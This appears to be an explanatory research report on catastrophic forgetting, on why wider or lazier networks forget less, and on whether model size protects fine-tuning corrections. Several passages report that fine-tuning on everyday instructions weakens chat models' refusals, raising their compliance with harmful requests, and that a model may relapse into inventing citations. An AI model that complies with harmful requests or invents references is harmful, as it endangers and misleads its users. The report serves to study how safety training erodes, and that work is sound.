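Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that researchers have used to weaken refusals. Freezing the output embeddings removed only 2.7% of the forgetting in one model and 0.3% in the other. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%, though the models then learned less. So the forgetting that fell sharply with model size in the Korean runs had a different main cause from the forgetting that a company's fine-tuning would produce.

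### Why wider networks might forget less

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger networks to forget less. A network can be made larger by adding layers or by adding units to each layer, which makes the network wider. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that increasing width reduces forgetting by a surprisingly large amount, even in networks trained from scratch. Adding layers did not bring the same benefit.

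The explanation starts with how much each unit has to change when the network learns something. Take a network with N hidden units whose output is

f = (1/√N) Σ w_i φ(h_i)

Here h_i is the input to unit i, φ is the function that turns it into an activation, and w_i is the unit's output weight. A gradient step changes each h_i by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The output adds up these N changes, each multiplied by another 1/√N, so its total change does not depend on N. A wider network can therefore learn the same thing while each unit changes less. Going from 64 units to 1,024 cuts the change in each unit to a quarter.

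In the limit of a very wide network, training hardly changes the units' responses, called features, and only adjusts how the network combines them. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which features change substantially. A lazy network behaves like a linear model, so an overlap between gradients measured before a round stays accurate throughout the round. The e^(−N/d) illustration then applies more closely, and each later correction would erase less of an earlier one in a model with more usable directions.

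Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, showed that this benefit depends on the scaling. With the formula above, which common software uses by default, forgetting fell as they made the networks wider. They also tried a scaling designed to keep features changing at any width:

f = (1/(γN)) Σ w_i φ(h_i)

The researchers multiplied the learning rate by γ²N to match. Each unit's input then changes in proportion to γ, whatever the width. Wider networks forgot as much as narrow ones when γ was 1. The researchers could make a network of any width lazier by lowering γ towards 0.

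In the main image task, overall accuracy after the whole sequence was highest at a γ of about 0.1. Above that, forgetting rose sharply and extra width brought no benefit. Below it, the networks forgot little but learned the new tasks less well. The best value was about the same across network widths. When the same networks trained on all the data at once, more feature change and more width both kept improving the results.

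This may explain an earlier disagreement. Other researchers found in 2023 that wide networks lost their advantage when trained for longer. Graldi and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that longer training moves the features further, so even a wide network leaves the lazy regime. If they are right, a large language model would also lose its protection against forgetting if a later round is long or uses a high learning rate. The Pythia results at high rates are consistent with this.

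It is unclear whether a language model in an ordinary round of fine-tuning is lazy enough for any of this to matter. Su and Zhang found that a linear approximation worked for small changes but could not predict which facts whole runs would erase, which suggests that the model often isn't lazy enough. Graldi and colleagues used small image networks without pretraining, and pretraining was what made size useful in Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments.

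### From old knowledge to corrections

These comparisons between sizes tested whether models could still recognise pictures, guess tokens in a passage, translate, answer exam questions or predict ordinary English text, but not whether they retained earlier corrections. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the comparisons also do not cover frontier models.

The closest evidence within a single model family comes from Jin and Ren's repairs of individual errors in FLAN-T5. With LoRA, the larger of the two versions kept more of its fixes and lost slightly less of its earlier abilities. This suggests that larger models may forget less, but it is only one pair of small models, and the fixes corrected single answers rather than recurring behaviors.

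The evidence gives little reason to rely on a model's size to preserve its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested three chat models of similar size, between 7 and 9 billion parameters, yet compliance with harmful requests rose more than four times as much in Llama as in Gemma. The difference probably has to do with how their developers trained them to refuse. The largest chat model that became more harmful after a single pass through everyday instructions had 32 billion parameters.

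Refusals also seem to weaken at much lower exposure than general knowledge does. Each of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's rounds had 5,000 examples. For an 8-billion-parameter model to reach even the largest Pythia model's 0.0034 tokens per parameter in a single pass, those examples would have had to average more than 5,000 tokens. They were almost certainly shorter, yet Llama's refusals weakened considerably. A low loss on old text is therefore not good evidence that a model's corrections are intact. The company's 70-billion-parameter model could start inventing citations again while still writing excellent English and passing its exams.

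A larger model's better memory could work against a correction. If size mainly protects what a model learned in pretraining, it probably also protects the habit of inventing references that the correction has to override. Tirumala and colleagues' result is more encouraging, since larger models better retained a small batch of text they had seen only once. But the later text in that experiment did not conflict with the batch, whereas later rounds of fine-tuning may well pull a model back towards inventing references.

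The company could test this on two models of different sizes from the same family. It would train both on the citation data until they passed the same share of test cases, then train both on the flattery and medical rounds, choosing the learning rate separately for each model. It should record each model's score before the first round, because the larger one may already invent fewer papers. It could then repeat the later rounds on the larger model with the data increased in proportion to its size, which would show whether any advantage came from the extra parameters or only from having less new data per parameter.
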